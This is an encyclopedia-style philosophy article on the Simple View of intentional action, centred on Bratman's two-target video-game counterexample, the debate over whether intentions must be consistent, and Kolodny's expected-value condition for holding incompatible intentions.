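# Trying without intending: the Simple View of intentional action and Bratman's video-game counterexample

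## Intending, trying and acting intentionally

The Simple View is the thesis that a person does something intentionally only if that person intends to do it. It belongs to the philosophy of action, which asks how the things people do differ from the things that merely happen to them. Michael Bratman (1984) named this seemingly obvious view in *Two Faces of Intention* and argued that it is false. His main argument concerns a video-game player who shoots at two targets while knowing that he can hit only one. The dispute matters because the Simple View, if true, would justify a common inference, that someone who did something on purpose must have intended to do it. Bratman notes that moral philosophers often take the view for granted.

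Anscombe (1957) began *Intention* by listing three uses of the word "intention": people express intentions for the future, they act intentionally, and they have intentions in acting. A driver can say at night that she is going to start her car at seven, start it intentionally the next morning, and turn the key with the intention of starting it. Anscombe thought it implausible that the word changes its meaning from one case to the next, and most later writers have agreed. They want an account that traces all three uses to one source.

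Intending, trying and acting intentionally are distinct, though they often occur together. On an ordinary morning the driver intends to start the car, tries to, and starts it intentionally, all within a second or two. The night before, she intended to start the car but had done nothing about it, and if snow keeps her at home she never will. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection of his papers from 1963 onwards, calls this "pure intending". If the battery is flat, she tries to start the car and fails. If her elbow catches the starter button while she reaches for a map, she starts the car without having intended or tried to. Philosophers disagree about what trying consists in, but for now we can use the everyday sense, in which she tries to start the car when she does something directed at starting it.

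### Now and later, and under which description

A distal intention is an intention to do something later, and a proximal intention is an intention to do something now. Bratman calls them "future-directed" and "present-directed" intentions. The driver's intention is distal at midnight and has become proximal by seven, when she reaches for the key.

Proximal intentions are less familiar than distal ones. It sounds odd for someone in the middle of starting a car to announce that she intends to start it, since she is already doing so. Bratman takes this oddness as a hint that philosophers should first work out what intentions are from the distal case, where they serve as parts of plans, and then apply the results to the present. This reverses Anscombe's order, since she took intentional action as the basic case. Bratman doesn't take the oddness to show that there are no proximal intentions, and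 Davidson offers a reason to believe there are. Someone writing the word "action" first writes the letter "a". At that moment, her attitude to writing the whole word is hard to distinguish from the pure intention she had just before she started. Almost every action takes some time and so has an early stage like this one.

A second idea, from Anscombe and Davidson, is that an act is intentional only under a description, so it makes no sense to ask whether an act is intentional without specifying one. In Davidson's example, I flip a switch, turn on the light, and illuminate the room. Without knowing it, I also alert a prowler that I am home. On his account, these are four descriptions of one act, which is intentional under the description "flipping the switch" but not under "alerting the prowler". Similarly, Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the arras but does not intentionally kill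 Polonius, even though the man is Polonius.

Davidson distinguishes actions from mere events by whether what the person did was intentional under some description. If I spill my coffee on purpose, I act. If I empty the cup on purpose, thinking it holds tea, I still act, because I emptied the cup intentionally, even though I did not spill coffee intentionally. If you jog my hand, the spill is not my action, because I did not spill anything intentionally under any description.

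### What the Simple View claims

Bratman states the Simple View as "for me intentionally to A I must intend to A", where A is a type of action under some description, such as starting the car or hitting the target. The person must have the intention at the time of the action and under the same description. If Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the arras, who is in fact Polonius, the Simple View implies that he intends to kill the man behind the arras, but not that he intends to kill Polonius.

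The Simple View requires a person who acts intentionally to intend the action only while performing it, so a proximal intention that arises together with the action is enough. Bratman says explicitly that the view does not require an earlier episode of intending. If it did, it would be false, because people wave, scratch and reach for their cups without deciding anything first.

The other misreading treats an intention as a relation between a person and one particular event. "She intends to start her car" can be true even if she never starts it, and then there is no such event. Her intention is general, since any of indefinitely many startings would carry it out. This matters later because the Simple View's critics ask what a person intends about a target that he misses.

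The thesis also gives only a necessary condition, since intending to do A and then doing A is not enough for doing A intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) illustrates this with a set of cases, one of which adapts an example of Davidson's. Betty shoots at Jughead, meaning to kill him, and misses widely. The bullet knocks down a branch, which releases a swarm of hornets that sting him to death. She intended to kill him and did, yet it is doubtful that she killed him intentionally. In another case, a waiter means to startle his boss by knocking over a stack of glasses, but the prospect of the boss's temper unnerves him so badly that he staggers into the stack. Here the intention itself causes the crash, but by the wrong route, which philosophers call a deviant causal chain. A third case involves no such chain. Reggie, who has bizarre illusions about his power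 over lotteries, buys a ticket with the intention of winning, and wins, but he has no skill that his success could be due to.

A full theory of intentional action would have to explain what is missing in each of these cases, whether that is a match with the agent's plan, competence, or the right sort of cause. The Simple View does not cover this, so its defenders can accept whatever the best answer is. A counterexample to the Simple View would instead have to be a case in which someone does A intentionally without intending to do A.

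### Why people believe it

Common sense leans towards the Simple View, and Bratman gives the reason, although he rejects the view. A driver starting her car surely intends something, and since starting the car is what she does intentionally, that seems to be what she intends. The view also explains why "intend" and "intentionally" share a root, since it holds that what we do intentionally is just what we intend and carry out in the right way. Kieran Setiya, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), treats a view like this as the simplest way to unify Anscombe's three heads of intention. On such a view, a single state of mind is directed at the action beforehand, guides it while it is going on, and supplies the further purpose with which the person acts.

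A more theoretical argument for the Simple View relies on the old idea of a volition, or act of will. Someone who does a thing intentionally seems committed to doing it in a way that goes beyond merely wanting to. If this commitment is a volition to do that very thing, and a volition to do A now is the same state as a proximal intention to do A, then the Simple View follows. Bratman finds this reasoning in Bruce Aune's *Reason and Action* (1977) and something like it in John Searle's *Intentionality* (1983), the two books he names as containing the view or something tantamount to it. Searle starts from a case William James described, in which an anaesthetised patient wrongly believes that he is raising his arm. Something was present in the patient's mind that is also present when people actually raise their arms, and Searle calls it an "intention in action". Bratman objects that the case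 shows at most that there is a volition. Calling the volition an intention is a further step, and he can find no argument for it in Searle.

Searle thought that those who reject the Simple View confuse intentions in action with prior intentions, so when they find no prior intention, they conclude that there is no intention at all. That would be a fair reply to anyone who thought that spontaneous waving refuted the view. Bratman says that his own objection does not rest on this confusion, and he is right, since his player's intentions can be as close in time to the action as one likes. Before Bratman, Georg Henrik von Wright had rejected the view in passing in *Explanation and Understanding* (1971), and Gilbert Harman had argued against it in *Practical Reasoning* (1976).

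On the desire-belief model, which Davidson's early papers inspired, an action is intentional because it stands in the right relation to the agent's desires and beliefs, and an intention is nothing over and above these. On what Bratman calls the Single Phenomenon View, intending and acting intentionally both involve a common state, and an action is intentional because of its relation to that state. The Simple View is the special case of the Single Phenomenon View in which the common state is an intention to do the very thing that one does intentionally. Bratman accepts the Single Phenomenon View but rejects the Simple View. He thinks that anyone who does something intentionally intends something, but that it need not be the thing they do intentionally.

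### The argument from doubt

Before Bratman, the best-developed argument against the Simple View turned on what people believe about their own chances. It has two premises.

The first is a strong belief condition on intention, on which a person intends to do A only if he believes that he will do A. Paul Grice defended a condition of this kind in his 1971 lecture *Intention and Uncertainty*, published in the Proceedings of the British Academy (1973). Davidson quotes the lecture's central example. A man says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, and his friend replies that he will enjoy it. The man then says he may not be there, because the police are going to question him that afternoon and he may be in prison by the evening. The friend protests that he should have said he hoped to go, or that he intended to go if he was not in prison. The protest seems reasonable, and Grice's explanation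 is that, strictly speaking, nobody intends to do what he is not sure he will do. Harman reached the strong condition by considering planning. One of his arguments, as Bratman reports it, is that the condition naturally explains how people reason from an intended end to the means.

If distal intentions require the belief that one will do the thing, proximal intentions presumably require the belief that one is doing it. Davidson supplied the standard case for the second premise. A man writes on a page with carbon paper beneath it, hoping to press hard enough to make ten legible copies. He does not know whether it is working, and has no confidence that it is. Davidson says that if it is working, the man is certainly making ten copies intentionally. Bratman, who puts the man at a typewriter, adds that he makes the copies in the way he was trying to, and that his success depends on his skill.

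Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person who intends to do A believes that he is doing A, or that he will.
2. A person can do A intentionally without believing that he is doing A.
3. So a person can do A intentionally without intending to do A.

The argument is valid, and if both premises are true the Simple View is false. Davidson, however, used his copier example to show that intending does not require belief. He held that the man *does* intend to produce ten copies. He treats Grice's example the same way. In Davidson's view, the man with the concert ticket spoke accurately and only misled his friend, because telling people what you intend often entitles them to count on it. The belief is therefore tied to stating the intention rather than to having it. Adding the doubts to the intention as conditions does not help either. If "I intend to go" must become "I intend to go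 if I am not in prison", it must also become "if I don't change my mind" and "if nothing prevents me", which leaves the speaker saying almost nothing.

The example supports two incompatible conclusions, depending on which principle a philosopher is more willing to give up. Someone who keeps the belief condition will conclude that the copier makes his copies intentionally without intending to, while someone who keeps the Simple View will conclude that he intends to make them without believing that he will.

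Michael Thompson and Will Small take a third view, that the copier is not a counterexample to anything. The dispute is mostly over Anscombe's claim that people *know* what they are intentionally doing, but it also bears on premise 2. Kirley (2022) describes their reworking of the case in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*. If the man can check the stack, remove the good copies and press again, he can know that he is making ten copies even when the first attempt falls short, much as someone can still be driving to a friend's house after a wrong turn. If he gets only one attempt, they say, his success is luck, and he no more makes ten copies intentionally than a lottery winner wins intentionally. So on their view, he is never intentionally making ten copies while doubting that he is making them.

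Kirley accepts the first half of this and rejects the second, arguing that it confuses surprise with luck. Suppose you name a number from one to six, roll a die, and win unless your number comes up. Winning would surprise nobody, but it would still be luck. Now suppose a dancer has mastered a difficult move in practice but steps on stage convinced that she will botch it. If she succeeds, she may be astonished, but she will have done it fully intentionally. Like the dancer, the one-shot copier has an ability that he could use again in similar circumstances, even though he doubts it. This seems right, and it fits the detail about skill that Bratman built into the example.

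Stathopoulos, in *Knowing Achievements*, explores the more drastic possibility that nobody ever intentionally does anything that depends on a success still to come, such as winning a race or producing ten copies. On this view, people intentionally run, or press hard on the paper, and may end up having won or having made the copies. This would let us reject premise 2, but it would also mean that a marksman could aim intentionally and never intentionally hit the target, which few people would accept.

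Premise 2 therefore stands up fairly well. Premise 1 is the problem, and it is why Bratman does not use the argument, though he would welcome its conclusion. He imagines that he intends to stop at a bookstore on his way home, but knows that he is absent-minded and tends to go into "automatic pilot" once on his bicycle. If he thought about it, he would be sceptical about stopping, because he may well forget. He lacks the belief that he will stop, though he does not believe that he won't. "Still, my plan is to stop", he writes, and it is hard to see what to call his state of mind except an intention.

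Defenders of the belief condition have a standard reply to cases in which the agent doubts he will succeed: he intends something less. The copier intends only to try to make ten copies, they say, and he does believe that he will try. Davidson thought this sounded wrong as a description of the copier. The reply works even less well for the cyclist. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Setiya discusses a similar case, in which a forgetful man intends to post some bills on the way to work, and asks whether the man even believes that he will try. If he forgets the bills, he won't try to post them, so if he doubts that he will post them, he also doubts that he will try.

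Intention may still require some kind of belief. According to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, philosophers widely accept some belief condition, and few would say that a person who puts his chance in today's lottery at one in a million intends to win it. Davidson thought that nobody can intend what he believes to be impossible. But these weak conditions don't support the argument against the Simple View, because the copier doubts that he will succeed without thinking success impossible or a one-in-a-million chance. Only something close to Grice's and Harman's strong condition rules out his intending to make ten copies, and that condition remains in dispute. *Uncertainty and Intention* (2023) argues from sentences such as "I will probably go to the store" that either intending does not imply believing or it does not imply commitment.

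Bratman thinks the strong belief condition is no more obvious than the Simple View itself. A defender of the Simple View can accept the copier case and keep the view by rejecting the belief condition, and the bookstore case more or less supports rejecting it on independent grounds. A critic therefore needs a constraint on intention that is harder to give up. Bratman proposes that a rational person's intentions must be consistent with each other and with the person's beliefs. This constraint allows the cyclist to intend to stop at the bookstore despite having doubts, but it rules out a pair of intentions that the person knows cannot both succeed. The two-target game is designed so that the Simple View implies that a sensible player has such a pair.

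## The argument from the two-target video game

Bratman builds his counterexample in three steps, starting from an example Robert Audi sketched in his 1973 paper *Intending*. The first two steps are consistent with the Simple View and establish what we should say about the player's intentions. The third step then makes those intentions look irrational.

### One game, two games, two linked games

In the first case the player has a single video game, in which he guides a "missile" into a target. He is good at such games, but this one is hard and he doubts he will succeed. He aims at the target and hits it, in just the way he was trying to and largely because of his skill. Following Harman, Bratman adds that the player wants to hit the target, because someone might aim at a target only to make sure the missile goes several inches to the right. It seems that the player hits the target intentionally,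 so the Simple View implies that he intends to hit it.

The case resembles Davidson's carbon copier, but it is a better example because the player steers by what he sees and stops when he sees that he has hit, while the copier only presses and hopes. Thompson and Small attribute a one-shot copier's success to luck, and would presumably say the same of a player with only one attempt. But a hit is harder to call lucky when the player was adjusting his aim all along. Bratman has no objection to saying that this player intends to hit the target. The player doubts that he will hit it but doesn't believe that he won't, so the intention is consistent with his beliefs.

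The second case adds another machine with its own target. The player is ambidextrous and plays both games at once, one with each hand. The games are equally hard, and he is equally doubtful of succeeding at each. He misses target 2 and hits target 1, again through skill. Missing target 2 doesn't make the hit on target 1 any less intentional, so the Simple View implies that he intends to hit target 1. But he was trying just as hard to hit target 2, with the same skill and the same weak confidence, so if he intends to hit target 1, he must also intend to hit target 2. The miss makes no difference, since a person can intend to hit something and fail.

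There is still nothing wrong with the player's intentions, because he might hit both targets. This step adds the symmetry between the targets, and a defender of the Simple View has no reason to object at this stage.

In the third case, the games are linked so that the player cannot hit both targets, and he knows this. If both missiles are about to strike at the same moment, the machines shut down. There is a reward for hitting either target, and both stay visible, so he can see which one he has hit. He decides to play both games because he thinks the better chance of hitting a target outweighs the risk of a shutdown. As before, he hits target 1 through skill and in the way he was trying to.

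Bratman gives no numbers, but a simple calculation shows that playing both games can improve the player's chance of the reward. Suppose each missile has a 30 per cent chance of being on course, independently of the other and whether or not he plays both games. With one game, his chance of the reward is 30 per cent. With two, the chance that exactly one missile is on course is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42 per cent, and the chance that both are is 9 per cent. Even if the machines shut down every time both were on course, he would do better by playing both. On these assumptions, if *p* is the chance for each missile, playing both is better whenever 2*p*(1 − *p*) is greater than *p*, which is true for any chance above zero and below one half. The difficulty of the games is therefore essential to the example, because a player who was sure of hitting whatever he aimed at might shut the machines down by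 shooting at both targets.

### Why plans need to be consistent

The third case threatens the Simple View only if there is something wrong with intending to hit each target. Bratman thinks there is, because of what distal intentions are for. People settle in advance what they will do so that their later actions, and other people's, can fit around it. According to Setiya, the benefits include being able to decide ahead of time for moments when they will be unable to think clearly, and to carry through projects that take months. Suppose the driver from the earlier example decides at night to start her car at seven and promises a colleague a lift, so the colleague stops looking for another way to get to work. If the driver also intended to stay in bed until nine, her plans would be useless to both of them, since neither could tell which part to rely on.

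To aid coordination, a person's intentions should fit together into one plan. Bratman calls intentions weakly consistent if they could all belong to a plan that doesn't contradict itself. They are strongly consistent if the person could carry out the whole plan in a world where their beliefs are true. Suppose I intend to have lunch in London and dinner in Paris on the same day. These intentions are weakly consistent, but if I believe that nothing will cross the Channel that day, they are not strongly consistent. Strong consistency is the more useful standard because a plan has to work in the world as the planner believes it to be.

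Intentions to hit target 1 and to hit target 2 would be weakly consistent in both two-game cases, since hitting one target does not by itself rule out hitting the other. They clash in the third case because the player knows that the games are linked. Bratman admits that his definitions are rough, and that cases where someone knows one thing under two names raise hard questions about consistency, but the player here knows exactly which two results exclude each other.

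This demand doesn't apply to desires. Bratman can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish his paper today, even though he knows he can't do both. If he *intended* to do both, he would be open to criticism. A desire can be sensible even if another desire outweighs it, but people build other plans on their intentions.

Intentions also combine differently from beliefs about what is likely. Bratman holds that if it is rational for me to intend A and rational for me to intend B, it should not be irrational for me to intend both. He uses this point against a proposal that intending to do something includes believing that one is more likely than not to do it. I may rightly think that I am 60 per cent likely to do each of two unrelated things but only 36 per cent likely to do both. Under the proposal, two rational intentions might therefore not fit into one rational plan.

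This demand is a standard for rational people, not a condition on having an intention, so it is much easier to defend than Grice's and Harman's belief condition. It allows that the absent-minded cyclist might intend to stop at the bookstore while believing that he won't, though other things being equal he would then be irrational. Because the demand is weaker, Bratman needs the further premise that the player is not irrational to draw a conclusion about what the player intends.

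Bratman justifies the demand for consistency on pragmatic grounds. Whatever people want, they are more likely to get it if their plans are consistent. Setiya notes that Bratman later added a second justification, that consistency makes possible a kind of self-governance that is valuable in itself.

### The argument, premise by premise

We can now set the argument out as five claims about the third case:

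1. The player hits target 1 intentionally.
2. The Simple View is true, so he hits target 1 intentionally only if he intends to hit it.
3. The targets are symmetrical, so if he intends to hit target 1, he also intends to hit target 2.
4. Strong consistency applies, so he would be irrational to intend to hit each target while knowing that he can't hit both.
5. He is not irrational.

Claims 1 and 2 imply that he intends to hit target 1. Together with claim 3, they also imply that he intends to hit target 2. Claim 4 then implies that he is irrational, which contradicts claim 5, so the five claims can't all be true.

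Bratman rejects the Simple View. If the player is rational, he lacks at least one of the two intentions. Since he has the same reasons for hitting each target and the same attitude towards each, he lacks both. He therefore hits target 1 intentionally without intending to hit it. The symmetry between the targets also rules out the suggestion that he intended to hit only the one he hit. Nothing in his mind favoured target 1 before impact, so on this suggestion his intention would depend on where his missiles happened to land.

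Bratman has another reason for thinking that the player lacks these intentions, based on how people actually behave rather than how they ought to. When people notice that their intentions conflict, they generally try to revise them. A driver who realises that she has promised someone a lift on a morning she means to spend in bed will change one plan or the other. The player knows that he can't hit both targets, but he feels no pressure to give up on either. If he had both intentions, he would be an exception to a regularity that helps us recognise intentions. This is some evidence for Bratman even if one doubts claim 4. A defender of the Simple View could answer that people revise conflicting intentions because the conflict would usually leave them worse off, and here it doesn't.

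Bratman points out that the same objection applies to a slightly weaker version of the Simple View. Jeremy Bentham distinguished consequences that people intend directly from those they intend only "obliquely", and Hector-Neri Castañeda later held a view along these lines. On this view, someone can bring about a result intentionally without intending it, as long as he intends something that he expects to lead to it. But the player doubts that he will hit target 1, so he intends nothing that he expects to lead to hitting it. To hit it intentionally, he would therefore still have to intend to hit it.

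The case also shows what is wrong with the volition argument for the Simple View. The player may will to hit target 1 and also will to hit target 2, since nobody has shown that volitions must be consistent. But if each volition were a proximal intention, he would be irrational. Bratman concludes that even if every intentional action involves a volition to do that very thing, such a volition is not an intention.

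### Two objections that Bratman foresaw

The player's intentions are proximal, but the argument that intentions must be consistent was based on distal ones. A defender of the Simple View might therefore accept that plans for the future must be consistent but deny that intentions about what to do now must be. Bratman replies that a player may start the day with a plan that includes the evening's games. When the evening comes, his intentions about the games become proximal, but they are still part of the plan, so they must still be consistent. Bratman also finds it implausible that some intentions should be exempt from a demand that applies to the others, since beliefs about the present have to be just as consistent as beliefs about the future.

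The comparison with belief is the weaker reply. Inconsistent beliefs can't all be true, which is a problem whatever time they are about. Intentions need to be consistent for the sake of coordination, and an intention formed and carried out within a second may have little to coordinate with. But Bratman doesn't need the comparison, because a counterexample takes only one case and he can stipulate that his player planned the games that morning.

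The other objection, for which Bratman thanks Kwong-loi Shun and the editors of the *Philosophical Review*, is that the player has an excuse for having inconsistent intentions. Strong consistency is required only other things being equal. If the player's best way to get the reward is to intend to hit each target, then perhaps he should have both intentions despite the inconsistency. Bratman's own justification for requiring consistency gives this objection some force. If consistency matters because it helps people get what they want, it seems odd to insist on it where inconsistency would help more.

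Bratman answers that the player doesn't need the two intentions. "What I need to do is to *try* to hit each target", he writes. Trying may require the player to intend something, such as to try to hit each target, but he can pursue the reward just as well without intending "flat out" to hit each one. He would gain nothing from the inconsistent intentions, so he has no excuse for them. Bratman allows that there may be people with peculiar characters who can pursue two incompatible goals effectively only by intending to achieve each, but the player need not be one of them.

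This answer works only if someone can try to hit a target without intending to hit it, which is one of the main points in dispute. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, reports that some philosophers think that trying to do something implies intending to do it. On their view, if the player can reasonably try to hit each target, he can also reasonably intend to hit each.

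Bratman raises a similar worry himself. Anscombe called trying to get something the "primitive sign" of wanting it, and trying to do something seems an even surer sign of intending to do it, so it is unclear what could show that the player lacks the intention. Bratman replies that intentions don't only move people to act, but also limit what else they can sensibly intend. If the player had planned in the morning to hit target 1, he would have had to rule out hitting target 2. His actual plans for the two targets don't constrain each other in this way. We can therefore distinguish an intention to hit the target from an intention merely to try, even when both lead to the same movements. This won't persuade someone who denies that intentions have to constrain one another, but it does show that the distinction is more than verbal.

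### Trying for each target and trying for both

The player is trying to hit target 1 with one hand and target 2 with the other, but he is not trying to hit both, which he knows is impossible. If both missiles were about to hit at the same time, he would lose his chance of the reward rather than come close to a greater success.

Something similar happens in ordinary life when someone who has lost her keys feels in her coat pocket with one hand and in her bag with the other. She is trying to find them in the pocket and trying to find them in the bag, but she is not trying to find them in both places.

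Attempts therefore don't combine the way Bratman thinks rational intentions must. It can be reasonable to try for A and reasonable to try for B when it would be silly to try for A and B together. If trying to hit a target always involved intending to hit it, the player's two attempts would leave him with two intentions that he could not put into one plan. If trying doesn't always involve intending, he can make both attempts without conflict in his plans.

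### Who rejects which premise

Di Nucci (2009), in *Simply, false*, sides with Bratman and answers objections from five philosophers: Hugh McCann, J. L. A. Garcia, Steven Sverdlik, Rowland Stout and Frederick Adams. Sverdlik (1996), in *Consistency Among Intentions and the 'Simple View'*, argues that Bratman's argument fails but believes there are other reasons to think the Simple View is false. Garcia (1990), in *The Intentional and the Intended*, holds that to do something intentionally is to do it in the way one intended to. Anyone who agrees with him will want to reject some claim other than the second.

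The replies that Setiya surveys usually challenge strong consistency. McCann treats it as a demand that other considerations can outweigh, while Joseph Raz, Niko Kolodny and Sergio Tenenbaum regard separate demands of this kind as a myth. Richard Holton instead appeals to partial intentions, by analogy with partial belief. Núñez offers a substitute for the demand but does not argue that anyone should give up the original.

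| Claim | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
| 1. The player hits target 1 intentionally | Thompson and Small, by implication, if he has only one attempt |
| 2. The Simple View | Bratman and Di Nucci; von Wright, Harman and Sverdlik on other grounds |
| 3. The targets are symmetrical | Nobody in Setiya's survey |
| 4. Strong consistency applies to the player | McCann, Raz, Kolodny and Tenenbaum; Holton, where the intentions are partial |
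| 5. The player is not irrational | Nobody in Setiya's survey |

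## Whether it is irrational to intend two incompatible results

Most of Bratman's opponents have disputed his claim that a rational player would not intend to hit each target when he knows that he can't hit both. If the player can rationally have both intentions, the video game is not a counterexample to the Simple View. On this account, he intended to hit each target, hit target 1 intentionally, and failed to hit target 2.

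Núñez collects three arguments that the player can reasonably intend to hit each target. In his slightly simpler version of Bratman's game, hitting either target wins and ends the game, and the player has two guns and loses nothing by firing both instead of one. One argument is the familiar one from trying. Another is that he can reasonably make hitting each target his goal, and some philosophers hold that intending something is just having it as a settled goal. The third is that whichever target he hits, he will have hit it intentionally and rationally, and some hold that doing something intentionally implies intending it.

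The argument from acting intentionally assumes the Simple View, so it doesn't help defend the view against Bratman. It shows only that someone surer of the Simple View than of strong consistency can reject strong consistency instead. The arguments from goals and from trying don't assume the view, and its defenders have relied on them.

### McCann on settled objectives

Hugh McCann defended the Simple View in *Rationality and the Range of Intention* (1986) and *Settled Objectives and Rational Constraints* (1991). His central idea is that having a settled objective means intending it. Someone may want to learn Portuguese for years without ever making it an objective. The player does more than want to hit target 1. He has decided to go for it, corrects his aim when the missile drifts, and stops when he sees that he has hit it. The same is true of target 2, except that he never sees a hit. If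 having a settled objective is enough for intending, he intends to hit each target, and these intentions are reasonable because his strategy is sensible.

Bratman can agree that the player pursues two objectives but deny that he intends both. This may look like a mere change of label. If it is a fault to be committed to two results that exclude each other, the player has that fault whether we call his states intentions, goals or attempts, since he seems committed to both results in everything he does. If it is not a fault, given how the game works, it is hard to see why he shouldn't intend both.

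Bratman's own first case adds to the difficulty. In it the two games are independent, and he says that the player intends to hit each target. Suppose the arcade owner then links the machines so that the player can't hit both targets, and tells him so, but he plays on, adjusting each hand just as before. On Bratman's view, if the player is rational, he no longer has either intention, even though everything the two intentions were supposed to guide continues unchanged. It seems simpler to say that he still has both.

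Bratman said of the earlier cases only that nothing in his argument so far ruled out crediting the player with these intentions. So he can reply that the player had been planning merely to give each game a try, which is why the news about the machines doesn't bother the player.

This reply relies only on the tendency of intentions to exclude incompatible aims. Bratman can't appeal to the fact that the player makes no further plans that depend on hitting target 1. Someone playing a single difficult game would be just as unwise to make such plans, and Bratman allows that this player may intend to hit the target. McCann can accept that intentions normally exclude incompatible aims but say that excluding them would not help the player in the linked games.

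### Adams, Sverdlik and Di Nucci

Frederick Adams, another defender of the Simple View, holds that trying to do something involves intending to do it. If Adams is right, the player can't get the better chance of the reward without both intentions, so the player has the excuse for inconsistency that Bratman said he lacked.

Sverdlik's objection is more interesting to a neutral reader because he isn't defending the Simple View. In *Consistency Among Intentions and the 'Simple View'*, he suggests that a special sort of example casts doubt on the consistency principle itself. He also points out that Bratman, in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, calls the requirement "defeasible" in "special circumstances" but doesn't say what these might be. This gap matters because a game in which aiming at two incompatible results improves a person's chances is an obvious candidate for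 a special circumstance. Unless Bratman can say what the exceptions have in common, he can't assume that the player isn't one of them.

Di Nucci maintains that none of these objections works. McCann responded in *Di Nucci on the Simple View* (2010), and Di Nucci answered him in *Rational constraints and the Simple View* (2010). Di Nucci's *Mindlessness* (2013) has one chapter on the Simple View and another on intention and rational constraints. He has a wider reason for wanting the view to be false. The book argues that people act rationally and intentionally when they act out of habit or skill without thinking, and he thinks this argument faces a serious problem if such actions require intentions that the agents don't have.

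Defending Di Nucci's verdict requires a different answer to each critic. Answering Adams requires a case, other than the disputed video game, in which someone tries to do something without intending to do it. Answering McCann requires showing that intentions have a function that settled goals lack. It isn't enough that the player's two goals can coexist without conflict, because McCann agrees and concludes that two intentions can too. Bratman's best candidate for this function is the role of intentions in larger plans. A rational person's intentions should be fit for that role even when nobody is building further plans on them.

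On McCann's and Adams's view, the player can reasonably intend to hit target 1 and reasonably intend to hit target 2. But he can't reasonably intend to hit both, because he knows that this is impossible. Anyone who holds this view must therefore deny that Bratman's principle, that a person with two rational intentions can rationally combine them, always holds. McCann and Adams can still accept the principle for most intentions.

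### Kolodny on why incompatible intentions are usually pointless

Niko Kolodny goes further than McCann. In *The Myth of Practical Consistency* (2008), he denies that there is a separate rational demand for consistent intentions that could be outweighed. On his view, people have reasons for and against the particular things they might intend. Someone with incompatible intentions has usually gone wrong about some of these reasons, and the inconsistency results from that mistake rather than being a further one.

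He therefore has to explain why it is usually pointless to have two incompatible intentions. One reason is that pursuing one often hinders the other. If two trains are about to leave from opposite ends of a station, every step towards one is a step away from the other, and someone who tries to catch both will probably miss both. Another is that a second intention often requires separate means. If I have paid a deposit at one restaurant for Friday evening, I could pay another deposit somewhere else, but at least one of them will be wasted. A third is that people often form an intention to settle a question. Someone who has spent weeks choosing between jobs in Leeds and Lisbon decides on Leeds so that she can stop deliberating and find a flat there. If she then also intended to take the Lisbon job, she would have undone the decision.

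Bratman's video game is an exception on all three counts. The player's hands don't interfere with each other, and in Núñez's version the second shot requires nothing extra. The player also doesn't need to settle which target to hit, since no other plan of his depends on it. In Bratman's version, the two attempts do compete a little, because two good shots at the same moment shut the machines down. If each missile has a 30 per cent chance of being on course, and the machines shut down whenever both are, aiming at target 2 as well reduces the chance of hitting target 1 from 30 to 21 per cent. The player accepts this because he doesn't mind which target he hits.

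Kolodny's other exception involves a hidden target. In a simple version, a target is behind one of two screens, the player has no idea which, and a shot through the correct screen always hits. He can't hit the target behind the left screen and hit it behind the right one, because it is in only one place. Still, he should fire through both screens if the extra shot has little downside. His doubts are only about where the target is, whereas in the video game they are about his skill. In both cases he knows that at least one of his aims will fail but can't tell in advance which to abandon.

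### When the second intention is worth having

Kolodny states when it is worth having both intentions as an inequality:

(1 − P(both) + P(max)) / (P(both) − P(max)) ≤ S/F

P(both) is the chance of achieving one result or the other if the person intends both. It is not the chance of achieving both results, which is zero. P(max) is the chance of success if the person intends only the result he is more likely to achieve. S is the value of success, and F is the value lost by having an intention that fails. The inequality assumes that intending both improves the chance of success, so that P(both) is greater than P(max), and that F is greater than zero.

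We can derive Kolodny's condition by comparing two expected values. Someone who intends a single result gains S with probability P(max) and otherwise loses F, so his expected value is P(max) × S − (1 − P(max)) × F. Someone who intends both results must fail at least once. With probability P(both) he gains S for one intention and loses F for the other, and otherwise he loses F twice, so his expected value is P(both) × S − (2 − P(both)) × F. Intending both is at least as good when the second value is at least as large as the first, and rearranging that inequality gives the condition.

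Suppose the player has a 0.3 chance of hitting each target and his two shots are independent. If we ignore simultaneous hits, as Núñez's version more or less allows, his chance of hitting one or the other is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.51. The left-hand side is then (1 − 0.51 + 0.3) / (0.51 − 0.3), or 0.79 / 0.21, which is about 3.8. The reward must therefore be worth at least about 3.8 times as much to him as avoiding a failed intention. If a failed intention is as bad for him as losing a pound, a five-pound prize is large enough to justify both intentions, but a three-pound prize is not.

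If two good shots shut the machines down, the chance of a reward falls to 0.42, and the prize must be about 7.3 times as good as a failed intention is bad. The table gives the required ratio, S/F, for other levels of skill, again with equal and independent chances.

| Chance of hitting each target | S/F needed if simultaneous hits are ignored | S/F needed if two good shots shut the machines down |
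|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.1 | 11.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | Never worthwhile |
| 0.7 | 3.8 | Never worthwhile |
| 0.9 | 10.1 | Never worthwhile |

Even without a shutdown, the prize has to be at least three times as good as a failed intention is bad. A second attempt does little for a very bad player, since it will probably fail too, or for a very good player, since he will probably succeed with one. In the hidden-target case, if the player is sure to hit the target through the correct screen, P(both) is 1 and P(max) is 0.5, so the prize need only be as good as a failed intention is bad.

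How much harm a failed intention does depends largely on what else depends on it. In an arcade it may do almost none, and then almost any improvement in the player's chances is enough to outweigh it. But if the driver who promised her colleague a lift at seven also intends to stay in bed until nine, one of these intentions will fail, and the failure may leave the colleague stranded. Kolodny can therefore accept most of what Bratman says about the usefulness of consistent plans, but they disagree about what follows when consistency isn't useful in a particular case. Bratman could say that people do better with a general policy of keeping their intentions consistent than by calculating each time. That may be true, but a good policy can have exceptions, and it isn't obvious that someone who correctly recognises an exception is being irrational.

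Bratman has a better reply, which the inequality helps make precise. Kolodny's calculation compares intending both results with intending only one. It leaves out a player who aims at each target but intends only to hit one or the other. If this is possible, he has the same chance of the reward, P(both), as a player who intends both results. He has no failed intention when he wins, and one instead of two when he loses. His expected value is P(both) × S − (1 − P(both)) × F, which is F more than the value of intending both, whatever the chances are. So as long as failed intentions are at all bad, the player should not intend to hit each target if he can aim just as well without doing so.

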